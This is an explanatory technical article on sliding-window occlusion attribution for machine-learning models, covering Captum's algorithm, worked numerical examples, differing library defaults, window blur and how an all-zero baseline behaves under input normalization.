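# Sliding-window occlusion attribution, and why an all-zero baseline can make it fail

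## What occlusion attribution measures

Occlusion attribution is a technique for explaining one output of a machine-learning model. An analyst replaces part of the input with a fixed value, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, then restores that part and repeats the process with the next. This gives every part of the input a number. For an image, the numbers form a coloured map, with the strongest colours over the regions that changed the output most when covered. The technique was first used on photographs in 2013, and researchers have since applied it to text.

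### The output under explanation

A model here is a function from numbers to numbers. An image classifier takes a photograph's colour values (its features) and returns a list of scores, one for each class, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball". An attribution gives each feature a number for its part in one of those scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?"

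An attribution explains one score, called the target output, for a single input. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the scores for "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball" have different attributions. If a model relies on fur in most dog photographs but on the collar in this one, a correct attribution for this photograph will point to the collar.

Analysts also have to choose the form in which to read the target output. Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

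probability of class c = exp(S_c) / [exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_C)]

where S_c is the logit of class c and C is the number of classes. A logit is a little like a candidate's count of votes and a probability like her share of the total. Her share can rise without a single extra vote if a rival loses some.

This difference affects occlusion scores. Suppose a model has three classes, with logits of 5 for "Pomeranian", 3 for "tennis ball" and 1 for "cat", which gives "Pomeranian" a probability of 0.87. If covering the ball lowers only the "tennis ball" logit, from 3 to 1, the ball gets a score of zero when the output is the "Pomeranian" logit. But the "Pomeranian" probability rises to 0.96, so the ball counts as evidence against the dog when the output is the probability. Probabilities also change little when they are close to 1. With a single rival class at a logit of 0, a fall in the winning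 logit from 9 to 6 lowers the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.9975, which few colour scales would show. Sarpong and Commey define the target output as the logit, while the first occlusion experiment plotted the probability, so two occlusion maps of the same photograph can disagree for this reason alone.

### Baseline, occluded input and out of distribution

Covering a feature means replacing its value with another value, called the baseline. If a yellow sticky note covers a face in a photograph, the baseline is yellow. An all-zero baseline sets every covered feature to 0 on the scale of the model's input. It is a common default, partly because earlier work used it.

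The occluded input is the whole input with one block of values, the window, overwritten. All values outside the window stay the same. The model computes its scores from this input as usual, with no signal that some values have been replaced.

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data the model was trained on, so training did not constrain the model's output for it. Similarly, someone who has only driven on dry roads may steer well or badly on ice, because their lessons didn't cover it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) points out that occluding parts of an input with placeholders such as black pixels often produces inputs far from a model's training data.

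### The grey square experiment

The method took its familiar form in a study of image classifiers, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus had trained a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters across an image in successive layers, on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The network classified well, but its accuracy did not show what it relied on. A network can label a photograph "car wheel" because of the wheel, or because of the bodywork and road that usually surround one. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether their network located the object or just used the surrounding context.

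They moved a grey square across a photograph and ran the network at each position. For each run, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the label with the highest probability. They also summed the activity in one feature map, the grid of responses that a single filter produces across the image. They chose the fifth-layer map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The paper gives neither the size of the square nor the distance it moved between positions.

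The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the feature map's activity also fell. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball".

In the second photograph, labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. In the third, which shows an Afghan hound among other objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. At some positions of the square, the top label was "mortarboard" or "academic gown". Zeiler and Fergus explain the mismatch by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps at once. Sliding the same square over the same photograph therefore produces a different map for each quantity recorded, and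 an analyst cannot substitute one map for the other.

In the 2014 conference version, Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and does not rely on broad scene context alone. The three photographs support this conclusion for those images, but they do not show how often it holds, and the paper reports no count over a larger set. They also do not show that the surroundings contributed nothing. A fall in probability when the dog is covered means that the dog mattered, but the background may also have helped.

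The authors also used the square to check another technique, which projects a feature map's activity back into a picture of what activated it. When the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in such a picture, the feature map's activity dropped strongly, and they took this as confirmation that the pictures were accurate.

The 2013 version includes a further test that the conference version lacks. Zeiler and Fergus took five frontal photographs of dogs, hid the same facial part in each, and measured how consistent the resulting change in the network's internal features was across the dogs. Lower numbers mean more consistency. In the fifth layer, hiding the right eye gave 0.067, the left eye 0.069 and the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. In the seventh layer, the facial parts scored 0.068 to 0.069 and the random parts 0.073, a difference within the margins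 of error. Five dogs is a small sample, and Zeiler and Fergus claim only "some degree of correspondence" between parts. The test does show that researchers can apply occlusion's basic comparison, the same input with and without a patch, to any number they can read out of a network.

### Occlusion-1

The smallest possible window covers a single feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, gave this version the name Occlusion-1 and defined the attribution of feature i as

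S(x) − S(x with feature i set to 0)

where x is the input and S is the target output. Larger windows follow the same pattern. The analyst subtracts the output on the occluded input from the output on the original, and where windows overlap a feature can take the average of the scores from all the windows that covered it.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this quantity with an example from finance. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. For someone who invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, it predicts $115,000. Setting the first investment to zero lowers the prediction to $10,000, so that investment's attribution is $105,000. Setting only the second to zero lowers the prediction to $105,000, so its attribution is $10,000.

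The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, ranks the investments in the opposite order, with 10 for the second and 1.05 for the first. Both rankings are correct. The gradient shows where to put the next dollar, while the occlusion score measures how much of the predicted total depends on the money already invested.

A positive score means that the target output fell when the feature was set to zero, so the feature's actual value had been raising the output compared with zero. A negative score means that the output rose, so the actual value had been lowering it. When Ancona and colleagues removed negatively scored pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, the target output rose, as expected.

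A score of zero means only that occluding the feature did not change the output. This can happen because the model ignores the feature, because the feature was already 0 and occlusion left the input unchanged, or because other features carry the same information. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. Both inputs therefore score zero, even though setting both to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

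The scores can also add up to more than the total drop in output. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies its two inputs, again with both equal to 1. Occlusion-1 gives each input a score of 1, because setting either one to zero lowers the product from 1 to 0. The scores add up to 2, but setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by only 1.

In both cases the arithmetic is correct, and each score measures how the output changes when one feature is removed and all the others are kept. Ancona and colleagues tested how well these scores predict the effect of removing several features together. They zeroed random sets of features and compared the change in output with the sum of the individual scores. For single features the match is perfect by definition. In all their experiments the correlation declined as the sets grew, though it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets in simple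 models. They recommend Occlusion-1 for finding the few most important features, and other methods for capturing how features act together.

### Why the method remains in use

Computing an occlusion score only requires running the model forward. Sarpong and Commey note that the analyst needs only black-box access, without gradients, weights or any assumption that the function is smooth. The method therefore works on decision trees as readily as on neural networks. It also works on models available only through an online interface, as long as the interface returns a numerical score. Sridhar and colleagues observe that such closed models are increasingly common, and many rival techniques cannot run on them.

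The main drawback of occlusion is that it is slow. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Zeiler and Fergus fed to their network, has 50,176 pixels, so covering them one by one takes 50,177 runs of the model, including one on the original image. In an overview of the field, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes occlusion-based methods as generally slower than the alternatives and generally good on faithfulness, meaning how far an attribution matches what the model actually uses. That assessment covers a broad family of methods, of which the sliding window with a fixed baseline is the simplest.

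The method is also attractive because its logic is familiar. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods share the same idea, in that each simulates the removal of features and measures what changes. They trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike in every respect except one. People reason this way when they leave garlic out of a dish to find out whether it was upsetting their stomach.

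A cook really can leave the garlic out. Most models offer no such option, because a function of 50,176 pixels needs 50,176 pixels before it will return anything, and an image with a hole in it is not a possible input. What the analyst would like to have is the model's prediction from the visible features alone. Covert and colleagues write this as F(x_S), where S now stands for the set of features left visible, and require that F not depend on the hidden ones. Occlusion fills the gap by definition:

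F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)

where f is the actual model and the 0 stands in every hidden position. The hidden values can no longer affect the result, since the model never receives them. But the model does receive the zeros, and the method treats them as if they were nothing. Sridhar and colleagues describe the premise, which many attribution methods share, as the assumption that blanking out a feature is a neutral act. For occlusion attribution it amounts to this: overwriting a region with the baseline is equivalent to removing the information the region held, and has no other effect on the output.

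## How the sliding window turns output changes into scores

Even if this premise holds, the method still has to turn a series of output changes into one number per feature. We can see how in the code of Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining models built in the PyTorch framework.

### The algorithm

Captum first runs the model on the intact input and keeps the result, f(x), where x is the input and f is the target output. It then works through the windows:

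1. Place the window at index 0 in every dimension, which means the first value of a list or the top-left corner of an image.
2. Build a mask m with the same shape as the input, holding 1 under the window and 0 everywhere else.
3. Form the occluded input x(1 − m) + b·m, where b is the baseline.
4. Run the model on the occluded input and subtract the new output from f(x).
5. Add this change to a running total for every feature under the window, and add 1 to those features' count of windows.
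6. Move the window by the stride and return to step 2, until the windows have covered the whole input.

At the end, Captum divides each feature's total by its count.

The expression in step 3 works like a switch. Where m is 0 it gives x·1 + b·0, the original value, and where m is 1 it gives x·0 + b·1, the baseline. If the windows have numbers k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the whole procedure comes down to one formula:

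score of feature i = Σ_k m_k,i · [f(x) − f(x_k)] / Σ_k m_k,i

Here x_k is the occluded input for window k, and m_k,i is 1 if window k covers feature i and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds up the output changes from the windows that covered the feature, and the denominator counts those windows. A positive score again means the output fell. With a window of one feature and a baseline of 0, the formula reduces to Occlusion-1.

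Every feature under a window receives the whole change in output. If covering a 15-by-15-pixel square lowers a logit by 2, Captum adds 2 to the total of all 225 pixels, including any that have no effect on the logit.

### Positions and edges

Along a dimension with D features, a window of width w and a stride of s, the number of positions is

ceil((D − w)/s) + 1

where ceil means rounding up to the next whole number. The window has D − w places to travel, and the 1 stands for the starting position. Because of the rounding, the last window can stick out past the end of the input. Captum trims it to fit, so the last window may cover fewer features than the others, although its output change counts just as much in the average.

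The stride cannot be larger than the window. A window of 3 with a stride of 5 would skip two features between positions. Their totals and counts would both stay at 0, so the formula would divide 0 by 0. Captum prevents this by stopping with an error.

The one exception to the rule is a dimension that the window spans completely. The window never moves along that dimension, so any stride is acceptable there, as an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Occlusion Sensitivity* explains. This is useful for colour images, which have three dimensions in PyTorch: colour channel, height and width. A window of shape (3, 15, 15) covers all three colours at once. A stride entered as the single number 8 applies to the channels as well, and Captum accepts it even though 8 is larger than 3, because the window already covers every channel. The same stride produces an error with a window of (1, 15, 15), which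 hides one colour at a time.

Captum has no default window, so the user must choose one. The default stride is 1 and the default baseline is 0. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* warns that the quality of occlusion scores depends on the baseline, so users need to choose it carefully. It lists black, white and the average of the two as common choices for images. A user who doesn't choose a baseline still gets a complete map, computed with zeros, but the meaning of zero depends on the scale of the input.

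### A worked example

For example, a model that returns the third value of its input outputs 4 on the intact six-feature input (1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1). With a window of 3, a stride of 2 and a baseline of 0, the formula gives ceil((6 − 3)/2) + 1 = 3 window positions.

| Window | Features under it | Occluded input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
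| 3 | 5, 6 | (1, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |

The third window would need a seventh feature, so Captum trims it to two. The averages are then:

- features 1 and 2 were under window 1 only, so each scores 4
- feature 3 was under windows 1 and 2, so it scores (4 + 4)/2 = 4
- feature 4 was under window 2 only, so it scores 4
- feature 5 was under windows 2 and 3, so it scores (4 + 0)/2 = 2
- feature 6 was under window 3 only, so it scores 0

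The scores are (4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 0). Five features score above zero, although the model uses only feature 3. Features 1, 2 and 4 score as high as feature 3 because they shared a window with it, so an analyst can't tell from the scores which of the four matters. A one-feature window would have picked out feature 3, but here every window that hid feature 3 also hid two other features.

As with Occlusion-1, the scores are not shares of the output. They add up to 18, but setting the whole input to zero lowers the output by only 4.

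### How many runs a map takes

The number of window positions in an image is the number along its height times the number along its width. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 15 by 15 window that covers all the colour channels can shift by up to 209 pixels in each direction. A stride of 1 gives 210 positions per direction, or 210 × 210 = 44,100 runs of the model. A stride of 8 gives ceil(209/8) + 1 = 28 positions per direction, or 784 runs. The intact image needs one more run in each case.

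If each run takes 0.01 seconds, the first map takes over seven minutes and the second about eight seconds. Captum can also put several occluded images into one call to the model. At 16 per call, the 784 images need 49 calls. This saves time on hardware that processes images in parallel, but the model still processes every image.

The stride also affects how many output changes each score averages. At a stride of 1, a pixel in the middle of the image lies under 225 windows, so its score averages 225 output changes, while a corner pixel lies under only one window. At a stride of 8, the last window in each direction starts at index 216, and only 8 of its 15 pixels in that direction fit inside the image.

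### What other libraries compute

Switching libraries may change the map even if the analyst changes no settings. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* page documents a version for models built in the TensorFlow framework. MONAI is a medical imaging library, and Huawei's MindSpore framework has an add-on for explanations. FoxAI calls Captum's code but sets some of its own defaults. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* is a MATLAB function. With their default settings, these tools work as follows.

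| Library | Fill | Output | Window and stride | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 0 | whatever the user's function returns | user's window, stride 1 | plain average |
| Xplique | 0 | logit, by its definition | 3 and 3 | no overlap |
| MONAI | fades to 0 at the window's centre | probability | 16, overlapping by a quarter | average weighted towards the window's centre |
| MindSpore | 0 | probability | for sides over 32 pixels, both 1/32 of the side, rounded down | total divided by the number of windows plus 1 |
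| FoxAI | random noise | as in Captum | 1 and 1 | no overlap |
| MathWorks | mean of each colour channel | probability | 20% and 10% of the input size | one value per position, then interpolation |

The fill is also called the baseline. FoxAI's documentation, like Captum's, gives the default as zero. But if the user passes no baseline, FoxAI's code draws random numbers from a normal distribution and passes those to Captum, so a user who trusted the documentation would report the wrong baseline. The numbers change with each call unless the user fixes the random seed, so two maps of the same photograph will differ. In the worked example, a random value of 1.3 in the third place would give an output change of 2.7, and a value of −0.8 would give 4.8.

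By default, MONAI multiplies the values under the window by a smooth pattern that is 0 at the centre and rises to 1 towards the edges, where the image stays as it was. The window therefore has little or no effect on a feature at its edge, even if the model uses that feature. Scaled down to three features, the pattern is (1, 0, 1). In the worked example, the third feature is at the end of both windows that contain it, so this fill would leave it at 4 and no window would change the output.

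Whether the score uses logits or probabilities can also depend on the model and the image, which the table doesn't show. Xplique defines its score with the logit, but by default its code uses whatever number the model returns for the class, so the scores are changes in probability if the model ends in a softmax. MONAI itself applies a softmax to the model's outputs if the image has several channels, and a sigmoid if it has only one, as in a greyscale scan. The sigmoid turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other classes, so a change in another class's logit affects MONAI's map for a colour photograph but not for a greyscale scan.

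MONAI instead reports the probability that remains when a region is hidden, so low numbers mark the important regions. Its 2020 version subtracted the new output from the original one, so high numbers marked them. That version filled the window with 0 and recorded one value at each window's centre. Its documentation gave the default window as five voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide, but the code covered four. The notes for MONAI 1.0 recommended the mean of the whole image to users who wanted to keep the earlier behaviour. MONAI's default settings can therefore mean different fills and opposite signs, depending on the version.

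### One set of output changes, several maps

The rule for combining scores where windows overlap can change which feature gets the highest score. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, a 2023 paper, gives a version of the algorithm that adds up relative changes instead of averaging absolute ones. A window that cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 contributes 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. The algorithm then rescales the map so that its values add up to 1.

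Applied to the worked example, with the same windows and a baseline of 0, four rules give four sets of scores:

| Rule | Scores of features 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Average of the changes, as in Captum | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 0 |
| Total divided by the number of windows plus 1, as in MindSpore | 2, 2, 2.67, 2, 1.33, 0 |
| Sum of the relative changes, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0 |
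| Average of the outputs that remain | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 |

The second and third rules favour features that lie under more windows. Both rank the third feature first, but this is not clearly an improvement on the plain average, because two windows overlap there. If all three windows had lowered the output by 4, a plain sum would give (4, 4, 8, 4, 8, 4), and features 3 and 5 would stand out only because of their position. The last rule follows MONAI in reporting the output that remains after occlusion, so it gives its highest number to the one feature that Captum scores at zero.

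MindSpore has an extra 1 because its code starts the count of windows at 1, while Captum's starts at 0. MindSpore's documentation describes the result as an average. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, MindSpore sets both the window and the stride to 7, so exactly one window covers each pixel and every score is half of the output change. This doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, but their scores are not comparable with Captum's.

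MindSpore also drops a last window that does not fit, whereas Captum trims it. In the worked example, MindSpore would never cover the sixth feature, so its score of 0 would mean "not tested" instead of "no effect". In an image of 250 by 250 pixels, a strip five pixels wide along the right and bottom edges goes untested. MATLAB users can either centre the first window on the corner of the image and trim whatever sticks out, or keep only windows that fit completely.

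Some versions do not average. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper known mainly for a gradient-based method, describes a map that stores one score difference for each location of the occluding square. Padding the image with zeros makes the map the same size as the original. With a window of 15 by 15 pixels centred on each location, a pixel's score depends on a region 15 pixels wide. Under Captum's average at a stride of 1, the same pixel's score depends on every window that covers it, and together those windows span 29 pixels. MathWorks also takes one value per position, but its default stride leaves gaps that it fills by smooth interpolation, so most of the colours in the map are estimates.

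Occlusion maps use different colour schemes, so each map needs a key. *Grad-CAM* uses blue for regions that lowered the class score when covered, which count as evidence for the class. MathWorks uses red for this evidence in its example, a photograph of a golden retriever.

To reproduce an occlusion map, a reader needs the window, the stride, the baseline, the output, the rule for overlaps, the treatment of the edges and the sign. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of models that detect depression from recordings of brain activity, reports most of these. The researchers replaced 50 consecutive time points in one channel with zeros, measured the drop in the probability of the target class, and moved the window 25 points at a time. They then took absolute values and "aggregated" them across each segment, which could mean they summed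 or averaged them. Because of the absolute values, a stretch of signal that raised the probability of depression gets the same score as one that lowered it by the same amount.

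## What the window's shape and stride change

In the worked example, features 1, 2 and 4 scored as high as feature 3, the only one the model used. The window caused this, not the zeros. A baseline of 1 would have reduced each output change from 4 to 3, but the change would still have been spread over the same features. Some errors in an occlusion map come from the window alone, and a better baseline does not remove them.

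### Blurring

A linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 + … + a_D·x_D + c

Covering feature j alone replaces x_j with its baseline value b_j, which lowers the output by

φ_j = a_j · (x_j − b_j)

Covering a window lowers the output by the sum of φ_j over the features in it, because the other terms cancel in the subtraction. Captum scores each feature by averaging these sums over the windows that cover it, so the map is a smoothed version of the one that a single-feature window would give. The same is true of any model that adds up separate contributions from its features, even if each contribution is a nonlinear function of its feature.

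At a stride of 1 and away from the edges, w windows cover each feature. Of these, w − 1 also cover its neighbour on a given side, w − 2 also cover the feature after that, and so on. The average works out as

score of feature i = φ_i + Σ_d (1 − d/w) · (φ_(i−d) + φ_(i+d)), for d from 1 to w − 1

With a window of 3, a feature keeps its own score, then adds two thirds of each neighbour's score and one third of the scores two places away. The six-value example, in which the model returns the third value, gives these results with a baseline of 0:

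| Window | Stride | Scores of features 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 2.67, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 |

In the middle of a long input, the second row would show a symmetrical peak of 1.33, 2.67, 4, 2.67 and 1.33. Feature 4 has the expected 2.67, but feature 1 scores 4 instead of 1.33. Only one window covers feature 1, and that window also covers feature 3, so no other result lowers the average. Scores near an edge tend to be more extreme because fewer windows cover those features. With a 15 by 15 window, a strong score in the corner of a photograph may come from something 14 pixels away.

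The third row depends on where the windows start. They cover features 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, so the map can only change in blocks of three. If the model used feature 2 instead of feature 3, and the value 4 moved there too, the map would stay the same. If both moved from feature 3 to feature 4, the map would become (0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4).

The grid can also hide evidence. Suppose four features have single-feature scores of (3, −3, 0, 0), and the window and stride are both 2. The first window covers the 3 and the −3, which cancel, so the whole map is zero. If the pair were one place to the right, the two scores would fall in different windows and the map would be (3, 3, −3, −3).

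A stride of 1 removes the dependence on the grid but not the blur, because the window's width determines how far a score spreads. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), a study of image classifiers of different depths, used a 5 by 5 window at a stride of 1 and averaged the overlaps as Captum does, which spreads a single influential pixel over a 9 by 9 square. The study measured each map's spread by its entropy, which is 0 when one pixel holds all the weight. By the formula above, applied in both directions, the map for a model that used only one pixel would have an entropy of about 4.2. The study found slightly higher entropy in shallower models of equal accuracy. The comparison is fair because all the models had the same window, but this much blur can hide differences between sharply focused maps.

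### Features that act together

Neural networks rarely just add up their features. A model that returns the larger of two inputs, max(a, b), gives both a score of zero when both equal 1, as we saw with Occlusion-1. A window over both gives a different answer, and a model that returns the smaller input, min(a, b), has the opposite problem. With a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0, the output falls by these amounts:

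| Model | Cover a | Cover b | Cover both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With max(a, b), either feature is enough on its own, as when a classifier recognises a dog from either ear. Small windows miss this kind of evidence because they leave a substitute in view. With min(a, b), the model needs both features, as when a classifier needs both a tyre and a hub to recognise a wheel. The separate scores then add up to too much, as they did when the model multiplied its inputs.

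Ancona and colleagues compared Occlusion-1 with Integrated Gradients on a trained network, using an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as the input moves from the baseline to its actual values, gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and Occlusion-1 did not. The researchers then set pixels to zero one after another, starting with the highest score. Removing pixels in Occlusion-1's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much while the others remain, but that removing several together lowers the output.

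The Shapley value, from game theory, divides such joint effects among the features. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible set of other features. For max(a, b), feature a adds 1 when b is absent and 0 when b is present, so its Shapley value is 0.5. For min(a, b), it adds 0 when b is absent and 1 when b is present, which also averages to 0.5. In both models, the values for a and b add up to 1, the true total. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses only the comparison in which all other features are present.

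They add that the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside. For this to hold, the features must be independent in their effect on the output as well as statistically. For example, two coin tosses are statistically independent, but if the model returns the larger result and both are 1, occlusion gives each toss a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) needed 262,144 runs per input to compute them for a model with 18 features. They also showed that one-feature occlusion with a zero baseline gives exact Shapley values for linear models. On handwritten digits, with a nonlinear network, occlusion seemed to overestimate some areas and underestimate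 others compared with their own approximation of Shapley values.

A larger window takes less compute, but it only helps when the features that can substitute for each other are close together. Suppose a model returns the larger of features 1 and 6, and both equal 1. No window of five features or fewer covers both, so the whole map is zero. A window of six gives every feature a score of 1, so the map doesn't show where the evidence is. A photograph with a dog at each side has the same problem.

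### Patch size in photographs

Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over a photograph to show the effect of patch size. The attribution map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. They explain that because networks are nonlinear, the number of features removed together strongly influences the result. The figure covers only this image and includes no measurements.

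The large squares may have revealed evidence that the small ones did not, but blur could produce a similar result, and a larger grey square is also further from anything in the training data. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, give a reason to take blur seriously. They joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell in the correct quarter. An even spread would score 25%. On the VGG11 network, smoothing the maps from two gradient-based methods raised this share considerably, and wider smoothing raised it more. In one grid, the original map highlighted both a dog and a wolf. After smoothing over 129 pixels, only the dog, the correct animal, kept a positive score.

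Smoothing happens after the model has run, so it cannot reveal substitutes that were missed when pixels were scored one at a time. It can only add neighbouring scores, so that scattered positive and negative values cancel. A large occlusion window does the same, as the linear model shows. A tidier map at a larger patch size is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the region as a whole. On a second network, ResNet18, smoothing helped only one of the two gradient-based methods.

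Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested attribution settings more widely, using 1,735 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. For one photograph, which a network labels "match stick" with a probability of 0.535, they changed only the patch size. The area of positive evidence around the flame grew with the patch, as expected from blurring. They also found that changing settings could greatly alter individual maps without the change showing in average accuracy scores across the dataset, so a good average does not mean that a particular map would stay the same with a different patch size.

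Rao and colleagues measured a further effect of overlap in a second version of their grid test, where they passed each photograph through the network's convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier. Covering one photograph could not affect another's score, so any attribution in the wrong quarter had to be an error. They ran occlusion on the image with a 16-pixel window and a stride of 8. They also ran it on the network's features at a middle layer and at the last layer before the classifier, with a window of 5 and a stride of 2.

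Rao and colleagues report that occlusion performed well at every layer, but slightly worse at the later ones. When a window straddles the border between two photographs, occlusion assigns the change in output to features on both sides, and these overlaps take up a larger share of the later, smaller feature maps. In ResNet18, a photograph 224 pixels wide shrinks to 7 positions at the last layer. The window is about 7% as wide as the photograph at the input and 71% as wide at the last layer.

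In the same study, RISE, which covers random patterns across the whole image, localised poorly in all the tests. Its masks often hide pixels from the right and wrong photographs at the same time, and both receive the same credit. A compact window limits this sharing to neighbouring pixels.

### Colour channels, sensors and time

In colour photographs, Ancona and colleagues set all three colour values of a pixel to zero at once. In their experiment on film reviews, they zeroed all 32 numbers that represented a word. Zeroing these values together suits questions about places in an image or words in a text. A window that covers only the red values leaves most outlines visible in green and blue, so the output of a network that recognises shapes may barely change, as in the max(a, b) example.

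Covering one channel at a time makes more sense when studying the channels themselves, for example to find out whether a network relies on colour. It also takes more computation, because at a stride of 8, the 784 window positions for a 224-pixel photograph become 2,352.

In medical sensor data, each channel often has its own meaning. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, by Šarčević and Frid, used recordings from 19 electrodes, cut into two-second segments of 400 time points. The study's (1, 50) window covers a quarter of a second on one electrode. At a stride of (1, 25), it has 15 positions per electrode, so each segment takes 285 runs. A (19, 50) window would need only 15 runs, but it would show only when the important signal occurred, not which electrode recorded it.

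Šarčević and Frid call the window size a compromise because a very large window may hide local patterns, while a very small one may not disturb features that are spread over time. They add that the 50% overlap makes the map more continuous. These reasons are plausible, but the results do not test them. Šarčević and Frid compare baselines for Integrated Gradients, but not window sizes for occlusion.

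The findings also made little use of the detail in time. A preliminary analysis of when important signals occurred was unstable across people and training runs, so the study averaged the scores over time and reported one number per electrode. A window of (1, 400) would have measured each electrode directly in 19 runs. The two approaches can disagree when a brain rhythm continues for the full two seconds. Covering a quarter of a second leaves plenty of the rhythm for the network to use, so every short window may score low on an electrode that matters a great deal. Another method in the study, which exchanges an electrode's whole signal between segments, avoids this problem.

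The length of a rhythm can provide a firmer basis for choosing the window. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) studied networks that detect faults in mains voltage. The voltage repeats 50 times a second, and each cycle spans 64 samples in their recordings, so they chose a 64-sample window. They argue that a shorter window leaves part of a cycle behind, so the output mixes evidence of the fault with effects of where in the cycle the cut fell. By the same reasoning, a quarter-second EEG window is too short for delta waves, which have fewer than four cycles a second. The study also includes an analysis of how much the results depend on the window and stride.

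Chen and colleagues used a stride of 8 samples, which they say gives the map a granularity of 2.5 milliseconds. That is the spacing between steps in the map, but the blur is much wider. Eight windows cover each sample, and together they span 120 samples, or 37.5 milliseconds, so a disturbance in a single sample would spread over almost two full cycles. A smaller stride would make the map smoother but would not reduce this blur.

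### Where window sizes come from

Researchers often take their window from earlier work. Rao and colleagues chose a smaller window for the inner layers because the feature maps there are smaller, but their main paper does not compare occlusion windows of different sizes. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adopted their values for the input and final layers, citing their paper as the reason. Shared settings make the two studies easier to compare, but they don't show that 16 pixels is a good size for either.

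General advice is also often untested. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, warns that large masks may remove several features at once, while small ones can amplify noise and give unstable estimates. The warning about large masks follows from the arithmetic of window sums. Whether small masks cause these problems depends on the network and the images, and the review's discussion of occlusion gives no measurements of this.

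In *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, Badger (2022) tried windows of one to four characters on models that read each row of a table as a string of characters. The paper reports results for two characters at a stride of 1 and describes them as consistent across inputs, but it does not show how the other sizes compared. In one task, the correct output was ten times the number in a single column, so the correct attribution was known in advance. Such a task would allow a direct comparison of window sizes, because any score outside that column's characters would have to come from the window, the baseline or a mistake the model had learned.

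## What zero means as a replacement value

Every occlusion score depends on both the window and the value that the analyst writes into it. In the linear model, a feature's score is a_j · (x_j − b_j), where b_j is the replacement value. Setting b_j to 0 is still a choice of baseline, even though b_j then drops out of the formula. The meaning of 0 depends on how the analyst prepared the input.

### The same number on different scales

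An ordinary image file stores each colour as a number from 0 to 255, where 0 is black. Dividing by 255 gives a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps black at 0. Many classifiers expect a further step:

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

For networks trained on ImageNet, the usual means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. After normalization, black is about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8, while 0 in all three channels is the dataset's mean colour, a brownish grey. Captum's default baseline therefore produces grey patches on these images. To get black patches, a user has to pass the three negative values as the baseline.

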